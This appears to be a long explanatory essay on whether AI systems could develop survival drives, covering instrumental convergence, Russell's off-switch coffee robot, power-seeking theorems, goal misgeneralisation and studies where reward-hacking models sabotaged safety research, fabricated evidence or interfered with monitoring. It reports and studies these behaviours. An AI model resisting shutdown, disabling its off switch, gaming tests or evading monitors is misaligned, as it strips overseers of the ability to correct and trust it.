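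The dispute matters most for the fear of death, because people who expect AI to be harmless usually give the survival instinct as their main example of something evolution built into animals and engineers leave out. If Turner is right, people have innate reactions to particular dangers, such as a dark shape expanding overhead, but no innate fear of death as such. A commenter on his post suggested that the general fear needs no special explanation, because death is obviously bad for nearly everything else a person values, and added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad. Another commenter disagreed, thinking that genes could pick out death through its links to things like serious illness and loss of consciousness.

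Neither of them had experimental evidence. But if the first is even partly right, much of the human wish to stay alive comes from learning about the world and working out what death would end. That part of the wish doesn't depend on a hypothalamus, and a machine with goals and a good model of the world could reach the same conclusion.

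## Would an AI protect itself with no survival instinct, as a means to its goal?

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. If the claim is true, a machine could protect itself without having evolved, and without a hypothalamus or any attachment to its own existence. That would undermine the premise that drives can only come from evolution, at least as far as behaviour goes.

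### Drives without circuits

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He called the tendencies drives, but he derived them from the pursuit of goals, so most of them are closer to instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) restate his reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Such a system has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it.

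The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the standard version of this claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by still being around later. It therefore has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.

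Bostrom thought that keeping the same goal was more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy disappears, as long as the others continue with the same goal. But if someone changes the goal, nothing may be left working towards the old one. He also noted that these reasons can fail when the means take too many resources. The sea squirt's larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock to attach itself to, then digests part of its own brain.

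### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In Russell's MDP, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button, although Russell gave the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

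In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, the chance that someone switches the robot off first is 0.1, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. The robot can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables it, so disabling is better.

A designer might respond by subtracting 0.2 whenever the robot disables its switch. That reverses the choice, but a higher chance of being switched off reverses it again:

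| Chance of switch-off | Penalty | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

More generally, let V be the value the robot would lose if someone switched it off, p the chance of that happening, c the cost of disabling the switch and q the penalty. Leaving the switch alone yields (1 − p)V, and disabling it yields V − c − q. The robot does better by disabling the switch when

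pV > c + q

With V at 1 and the penalty in place, this happens once p is above 0.21.

Russell claimed that his robot would press its button however small the chance of being switched off. That holds only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it subtracts 0.01 and there is no other penalty, the robot should not press the button when the chance of being switched off is below 1 in 100.

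The condition also shows what else matters:

- **A longer task.** Suppose the robot will fetch a cup a day for ten days, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off for good before it starts. It can then expect to lose a whole cup's worth of value, nearly five times the cost and penalty combined.
- **A replacement.** If another robot would take over and succeed 95 percent of the time, a switch-off would lose only 0.05 of the coffee's value. The expected loss is 0.005, so disabling the switch is not worth even the cost of 0.01. An animal with a fear of predators does not stop running because a sibling could take its place.
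- **Ignorance.** A robot whose model of the world contains no off switch will treat p as zero and do nothing about it.

### LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio

In September 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to his and Zador's Terminator essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments. The commenter Elliot Olds began by saying that LeCun had never addressed the main worry, which is that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal. Olds gave the example of an AI that aimed to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist being shut down because that would interfere with making money. Russell added the example of the coffee robot, and Bengio asked LeCun for his response.

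LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and then people can turn it off. He was right about this robot, because V falls to zero when the coffee arrives. But that doesn't help anyone who needs to stop the robot before then, and Olds's trading system would never finish its task.

Bostrom had already argued that even a limited goal might not have a clear end. An agent that had made exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided that no other action had a higher expected value. A small penalty for further effort is enough to prevent this. If the robot is 99.9 percent sure that it delivered the coffee, only about 0.001 is still at stake. A 0.1 chance of losing that lowers the expected value by 0.0001, a hundredth of the penalty for disabling the switch. LeCun's reply therefore works for tasks with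 a definite end and agents that are penalized for further effort. Designers can choose to build such agents, but they also have commercial reasons to build agents that don't meet these conditions.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguards. He argued that only very stupid people would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add new terms later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly asked why anyone would build a coffee machine that did not know that coffee isn't worth a human life.

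The penalty of 0.2 is a safeguard of this type. A larger penalty would work better, but it would still cover only the actions its designers thought of. Suppose the penalty applies to tampering with the switch, but the robot can hide the remote control instead and lose 0.05. Hiding it yields 0.95, compared with 0.90 for leaving it alone. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

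Russell also argued that people put the wrong objectives into machines all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook must have started with the wrong objective, on a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it showed that people notice such mistakes and fix them.

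Both of them were right about Facebook. It is harder to say whether people could still correct a system that could foresee the correction. LeCun thought that machines would be much easier to control than people because engineers can modify their objectives directly. But if Bostrom is right that agents have reason to protect their goals, a capable agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent that modification. Bengio added that more powerful agents can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, and that their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. Safeguards could still work, but "we would add brakes" is a plan for research, and safety researchers are still working on the problem.

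Zador questioned whether killing the human was the robot's best plan. A robot that was not omnipotent would risk retaliation, perhaps from protector robots that people had built, and an omnipotent one would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct but unnatural solution.

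Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. His argument was the stronger one. Retaliation raises c and may well make violence a bad plan in the real world, but it also makes quieter forms of self-protection more attractive by comparison, such as putting a force field around the off switch.

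LeCun and Zador also proposed a second AI to police the first. LeCun claimed that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. This might be true of chess programs, but he gave no reason to think it would hold in an open-ended conflict. When he later suggested using powerful AI systems to set other systems' objectives, Bengio warned that a network that learns to judge another tends to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed judge does not work well.

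LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. Otherwise, he said, it would be hard to explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate one another. None of the replies addressed this argument. Orangutans don't show that instrumental goals are weak, because an animal that mostly lives alone has little to gain from dominating others.

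In the coffee case, the robot should give up anything worth up to pV to keep the switch from working. If it is certain that someone will switch it off, pV is the full value of the coffee, so the instrumental motive is as strong as the goal it serves. Bostrom makes a related point in criticising Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but doing so helps with most goals and most people do it.

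LeCun's claim is more plausible if it is about how reliably an agent protects itself. A hungry mouse doesn't have to work out that food will keep it alive, but an agent with only an instrumental motive has to see that protecting itself serves its goal before it will do so. An agent that plans badly, or only occasionally, could have a strong reason to protect itself and never act on it.

Bengio thought the argument depended on whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability that they can, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

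### How often is avoiding shutdown the best policy?

Alex Turner was already trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence when this debate took place. He later criticised both sides for not asking how probable it is, given an environment and some beliefs about what an agent's objective might be, that seeking power is optimal or that the agent learns to seek it. The criticism is fair, because Russell's MDP proves that self-protection is optimal in one case but can't show how common such cases are. Zador claimed that killing all humans is optimal in a vanishingly small share of scenarios, but he had no way to measure that share.

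In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix the environment, vary the reward function, and count the reward functions for which a given action is part of an *optimal policy*. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot can settle permanently into one of four states: switched off, in the kitchen, in the hall or on its charger. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so it settles in the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75 percent. With n alternatives to being off, the robot avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of the assignments, which is 99 percent when n is 99.

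Their theorem is more general. It covers any reward function together with every way of redistributing its rewards over the states, a set called the function's *orbit*. Suppose the agent can settle into either of two separate groups of states, and the larger group contains a copy of the smaller one. Under some technical conditions, at least as many reward functions in every orbit make the larger group the better choice as make the smaller one better. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so usually fewer reward functions make it the better choice than make the agent's other options better.

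Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules of the game but consider every possible reward function in place of the score. Most of these functions are unlike the score, but most still make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, because dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

They also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve whatever goal it might have:

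POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over possible reward functions. V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent doesn't control. γ is the discount factor from the dopamine formula, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only stay there. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

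It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power in this sense, since seeking power can be a less direct route to a goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet when rewards are random, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

The theorem has serious limits, several of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It covers optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Real environments rarely meet these conditions, and real systems are rarely optimal. The theorem also counts every redistribution of rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones. Turner and colleagues conclude that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

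The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller counted being off in the kitchen, off in the hall and off on the charger as separate states, there would be three "off" states and three "on" states, and the robot would avoid shutdown in only half of the cases. Someone who uses the theorem to predict behaviour has to justify treating shutdown as one state and the alternatives as many.

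### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a similar result can hold for agents that are not optimal. The agent's decision-making only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as which outcomes it values, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of the possible outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings will lead the agent to stay on. This holds for a range of decision-makers, including some that learn by exploring.

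*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection that training does not pick goals at random. It considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

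Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a new state that the agent can keep returning to gives a goal under which shutdown is not the best choice. The new goal fits the training just as well, because training never reached either state. If there are n such new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

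The proof relies on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once, while it can collect the others repeatedly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a state that the agent can reach immediately and stay in counts for ten times its reward, so the agent would choose shutdown only if the shutdown reward were more than ten times as large.

Two of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list are especially doubtful. One is that training chooses at random among the goals that fit. In practice it may strongly favour some goals, and those might be harmless. The other is that no reward is negative. If the agent received a small negative reward for every minute it ran, shutting down could easily be its best option. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all. Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as the goal of a trained system, because reward changes the network's connections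 and does not specify what it should aim for. A theorem about reward functions therefore doesn't directly predict what a trained network will pursue, which depends on how training shapes it.

### Useful does not mean pursued at any cost

Even when self-protection or power would help an agent, the agent may have other reasons not to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate, each stronger than the last. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, the second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means, and the third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also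 values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad's other values work like the penalty q in the coffee example, except that they cover far more than one forbidden action. This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone, but it depends on the agent actually having such values, strongly enough to outweigh what it stands to gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a formal model to show what happens without them. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions and may be completely indifferent to what happens in some of them. If it can take resources from one of those regions without any lasting loss, doing so never makes it worse off, and it leaves the region alone only if its goals give it a specific reason to. It trades with others only while trade brings it more than taking by force.

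Thorstad thinks that current AI systems have something like the missing values. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own over a long task.

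In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He doubts that the claim will predict much, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This suggests that instrumental convergence is a poor guide to ordinary decisions among several modest options, but a better guide to stark choices, such as whether to keep running or be shut off.

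*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) responds to the argument that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI will not share. Carlsmith notes that some versions of this argument ignore instrumental convergence, the worry that AIs will seek power because it is useful for pursuing their objectives, not because people do. He takes more seriously the argument that evolution was not aimed at producing animals that do not seek power, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that do not, and this might not be very hard. Zador and LeCun would make a better case with this argument than by pointing to the absence of evolved circuits.

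### What self-protection requires

The coffee robot protects itself without anything like a hypothalamus, so behaviour that looks like a survival drive does not need a drive circuit. The robot does have to compare possible futures, whereas a mouse runs from an expanding shadow with no plan and no concept of death. LeCun relied on this point in 2019 when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained the systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks with no regard to the objective. That was a reasonable description of most systems then. It is less accurate now, because companies run language models as agents that plan and act over many steps. Researchers have begun to test whether such agents resist being shut down.

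To protect itself as a means to its goal, a system must be able to plan, and its model of the world must include the possibility of shutdown and how that would affect its task. A chess program may plan very well within a game, but it has no reason to protect the computer it runs on because its model contains only the board. The system's goal must also extend past the moment when someone might switch it off, and matter enough to outweigh the disadvantages of resisting. A system that aims only to answer the current question well has little to gain from still running tomorrow.

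If the robot loses any of these, it should stop protecting itself, so staying switched on is an instrumental goal and not a drive-like disposition. The two would be hard to tell apart in a machine whose task never ended, because it would always have a reason to stay on.

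## How could training produce a lasting drive that nobody designed?

Russell's coffee robot has no reason to guard its off switch once it has delivered the coffee. A mouse eats when a researcher stimulates its hunger neurons, whether or not it needs food. For a trained system to resemble the mouse, training would have to give it a tendency that persists even when it serves no purpose. Engineers seldom set out to create such a tendency, but they choose a score and let training find whatever raises it, which may produce tendencies that nobody intended.

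### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who had studied agents that maximise reward, argued in 2022 that it is usually a mistake to say, as people often do, that engineers give a system a goal by choosing its reward. In the common methods for training a network by trial and error, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network's connections, and the network itself may contain nothing that represents reward.

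A very small example has only one adjustable number, x. An agent in a corridor turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−x) and otherwise turns left. After each right turn that earns a reward r, a standard training rule changes x by

Δx = α × r × (1 − p)

where α sets how fast the agent learns. If x starts at 0, and α and r are both 1, the first rewarded right turn raises x to 0.5 and the chance of turning right from 50 to 62 percent. Two more raise x to 1.17 and the chance to 76 percent. The agent now favours turning right, but r appears only in the training rule. When the engineers stop training, r disappears and x stays at 1.17.

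Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. A press would strengthen an interest in the button only if something like that interest was already affecting the robot's behaviour.

One objection is that training favours whatever collects the most reward, so a sufficiently trained system should end up aiming at reward. Turner replies that training equally favours anything that always accompanies reward, and that natural selection favoured leaving descendants without producing people who care mainly about that. This is a good reply, but it shows only that aiming at reward is not inevitable.

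Other objections limit the claim. Designers build some systems to plan by using a reward function to compare possible futures, and those systems do aim at reward. Language models also read about reward before anyone trains them with it, so reasoning about how to get a high score can occur early in that training and grow stronger. Turner accepted this point in 2025 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

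An animal's reward circuits stay active for life. If a place stops providing food, the dopamine signal dips and the place loses some of its value. Companies often freeze a network's connections before releasing it, so missing an expected reward can no longer change them. Persistence is therefore weak evidence that a trained tendency resembles a drive, since a frozen network keeps its useless tendencies as well as its useful ones. The network's behavior when circumstances change is more informative.

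### Goals that matched the reward in training

The CoinRun agent ran past a coin that researchers had moved, but it still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

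One way to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from other failures is to compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent scores badly but its path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9 percent of pursuing a goal by this method. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7 percent. The method requires a list of possible goals and the probability of each, which is manageable for a grid but not for most real systems.

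In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, so going to the coin, going to the wall and going right all got the same reward. Langosco and colleagues separated going to the wall from going right by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The acting part ran past the place that the estimating part rated most highly. The two parts had learned different things, so it is too simple to say that training replaced the intended goal with one wrong goal.

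Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a program that switched randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often in the path of anything heading right. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

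More varied training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But designers have to know which goals to separate, and this is easy with a coin and a wall. The agent also needed more variety in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. It kept using the top right corner as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area there, even though the corner no longer reliably led to cheese.

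The result most like an appetite comes from a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already held, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

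Collecting useless keys delayed the agent's rewards, and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a chest worth 1 if opened now is worth only 0.35 after a ten-step detour. Wolfe's chimpanzees likewise learned to work for poker chips, but they preferred chips that bought grapes to chips that bought nothing. This agent had stopped learning, so it was still drawn to keys after they had lost most of their use.

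### The best reward to build into a learner

In the maze, the agent needed a key to open a chest, so an attraction to keys helped it earn rewards during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce such substitute goals when they are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. The same pattern appears in evolution, which favours leaving descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

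*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) treats this as a design problem. It separates *fitness*, which measures success over an agent's whole lifetime, from the reward function the agent learns from. To evaluate a candidate reward function, one lets agents learn from it in a range of environments and measures their average fitness. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average, and it may not be the one that simply rewards fitness.

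Langosco and colleagues cite the finding that learners with limited experience or computing power often do better by the true measure of success when they learn from a substitute. Suppose an animal must choose correctly between two doors ten times in a row to reach a mate, and a wrong door sends it back to the start. If only mating is rewarding, an animal that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. It learns nothing from failures, since it expected no reward and received none. In a lifetime of 100 attempts, it has about a 9 percent chance of ever reaching the mate.

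Suppose there is also a small reward behind each correct door, and the animal remembers which doors gave one. On average it makes one wrong choice before finding each correct door, so it should reach the mate on about the 11th attempt. The small rewards do not themselves increase fitness, but an animal born with them is far more likely to reproduce.

Hunger fits this account well. Reproduction happens too late and too rarely to be a useful signal for learning which bushes have berries, but a meal is rewarding within minutes. Curiosity probably evolved for a similar reason, because information gathered today may not help for months. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that doing something for its own sake and doing it for an external reward lie on a continuum, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

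These simulations show which rewards a good search would find, but not that hunger or curiosity arose this way. The same reasoning applies to people who build AI. An engineer who tries several reward functions and keeps the one whose agents complete the most tasks is searching by hand for a good substitute reward. If agents with a small bonus for staying in operation finished more tasks, the engineer might keep the bonus without intending to create a survival drive.

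An engineer could also reward a robot only for keeping internal quantities such as its temperature and battery charge stable, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals. The engineer would have designed the basic drive, but the robot would have to learn what satisfies it. If its battery was low every time it came near a charger in training, it might learn to seek chargers regardless of its charge. It would then keep visiting them with a full battery, much as people eat cake when they are not hungry, even though the engineer had rewarded only a stable charge.

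### Learned systems that search for themselves

The corridor agent has a habit and does not compare plans, but training could also produce a network that does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. The training process is the *base optimiser*, which searches for network settings that score well. An image classifier is the result of such a search but does not usually search for anything itself.

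If a network does search, the goal of its search may differ from the score its designers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two match *inner alignment*. Similarly, evolution acted as a base optimiser and produced people who make elaborate plans for things other than having descendants.

A mesa-optimiser with the wrong goal would be more worrying than the CoinRun agent, because it could find new means to that goal, possibly including staying switched on, in situations it had never met in training. But an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching for ways to reach it, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Their results show that training can produce the wrong goal, but are not evidence that the network plans how to achieve it.

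### Learning to imitate people who have drives

Language models may also acquire lasting tendencies from the enormous amounts of text they first learn to predict. People wrote most of this text, and they constantly wrote about their hunger, ambition and fear of death. A network that predicts their writing well has to learn how people with these drives speak and act, even though nobody copies a hypothalamus into it.

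*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many different characters during pretraining on text. Later training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On this account, the Assistant's tendencies come partly from the kinds of character in the text. If training makes it act as a resentful person would, it may acquire other traits that usually go with resentment, even though no reward encouraged them.

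The proposal comes from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it does not rule out other explanations. Anthropic says it is less sure whether later training also gives models goals that do not belong to any simulated character. It also doubts that the account will remain as accurate for models with longer and more intensive later training. This matters for drives because a tendency that belongs to a character might disappear when the model plays a different one, whereas a goal outside the character would probably remain.

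### When a bad habit spreads

If a language model learns a character along with a habit, training it in one narrow kind of bad behaviour should affect its other behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that this can happen. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the paper (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no such answers.

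The comparison models are more informative than the headline rates. In a report on an earlier stage of the work, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither group became hostile, over six training runs each. Since the same flawed code had a different effect when there was an innocent reason for it, learning to write bad code cannot by itself explain the hostility in the other models. The result fits the idea that those models learned what kind of character would write such code without an innocent reason.

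Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that ordinary training could have a similar effect if it accidentally rewarded cheating. They used programming tasks from the company's real training process, in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers first taught the models about the cheats, either in a prompt or through invented articles added to their training text. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

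Preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* all reduced the spread. Inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, worked most reliably. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer leads to other misbehaviour. This is odd if reward alone determines what a system learns, because the cheating and the reward are the same with or without the prompt. It makes more sense on Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever led to the cheating. That might be a willingness to deceive in ordinary training and a willingness to do what the prompt allows in inoculation prompting.

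### What later experiments found

Outside researchers could not check the result directly because they had no access to Claude's connections or Anthropic's training tasks. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes of Olmo, a model anyone can download. They trained both on invented documents about the cheats and then on tasks that rewarded cheating, running each training procedure twice with different random starting conditions. In one test, the model played a trading assistant at a firm that would expand its AI programme if a human manager were caught breaking the rules, and the model could fabricate the evidence. In another, it could stop the firm from installing a system to detect misbehaving AI.

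| Model and run | Fabricated evidence against a colleague | Interfered with monitoring | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The colleague test accounts for most of the overall score, which covers several tests. Such uneven results are weaker evidence of a general change of character than Anthropic's results, especially as the smaller model's score rose slightly even in training that left no way to cheat. Two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit, and the highest rates in the two tests above came from models with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues had corrected the tests so that they no longer counted confused or garbled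 answers as hostile, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a correct solution would fail. Five runs in which the prompt described the cheats had final misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, averaged over ten measures. Models that learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

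They then tried to inoculate the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tasks. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its scores were worse, between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs. These were the four highest scores of the nine runs, and the probability of this happening by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008.

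Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary text had already taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and that the new documents strengthened this association more than they changed it. Their documents did work when the existing association was weaker. After reading invented documents in which cheaters preferred to judge actions by their consequences, the model adopted that moral outlook once it learned to cheat. The study used one model and one set of tasks, so it does not show how general this is. But it suggests that asking a model about its values is an unreliable way to predict what further training will do to it.

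A third group, Yudelson and Ivanov, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them that cheating was possible (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, June 2026). The models discovered ways to cheat, used them on unfamiliar tasks, and cheated at chess against a computer opponent. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of broader misbehaviour, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

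Both models could become broadly misaligned, as they did after training on examples of insecure code. The difference may therefore lie in how they learned to cheat. In the experiments where cheating led to broader misalignment, a prompt or set of documents had described the cheats to the model, which might have made it treat cheating as one recognisable kind of bad conduct. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest something similar. But when they told a model that cheating was evil after it had learned to cheat, it kept cheating without getting worse in other ways. This is some evidence against the explanation, though the habit had already formed by then.

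Their result also bears on whether models learn to pursue reward as a goal. A model that sought reward in general should have exploited every task where doing so could raise its score. These models did so mostly on tasks that resembled their training, and often gave up after one attempt on others. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. This fits Turner's account better than a drive for reward would.

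### Selection among training runs

The two runs of the smaller Olmo model used the same training procedure, but one fabricated evidence 65 percent of the time and the other 39 percent. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on their tests are therefore choosing among different dispositions, even if unintentionally. If they also build the next model from the chosen one, its tendencies can pass on. These are the conditions for evolutionary selection, although a company makes very few choices compared with the number of animals that live and die in a species.

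The effect of selecting among versions of a model depends on what the tests reward. Developers would probably reject a version that misbehaves openly, so selection could remove bad tendencies. But a version that cheats where the tests cannot detect it may look better than an honest one, and selection would then favour it even if nobody wanted a cheating model.

### Which results look like a drive?

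The experiments meet the three tests for a drive-like disposition to different degrees:

| Tendency | Persists across tasks | Competes with other aims | Continues when it serves no purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running right in CoinRun | Only within one game | No evidence | Yes |
| Collecting keys | Only within one game | Yes | Yes |
| Cheating, in Yudelson and Ivanov's models | Mostly in similar tasks | Yes | No evidence |
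| Hostile behaviour after narrow training | Yes, but unevenly | Unclear | Sometimes |

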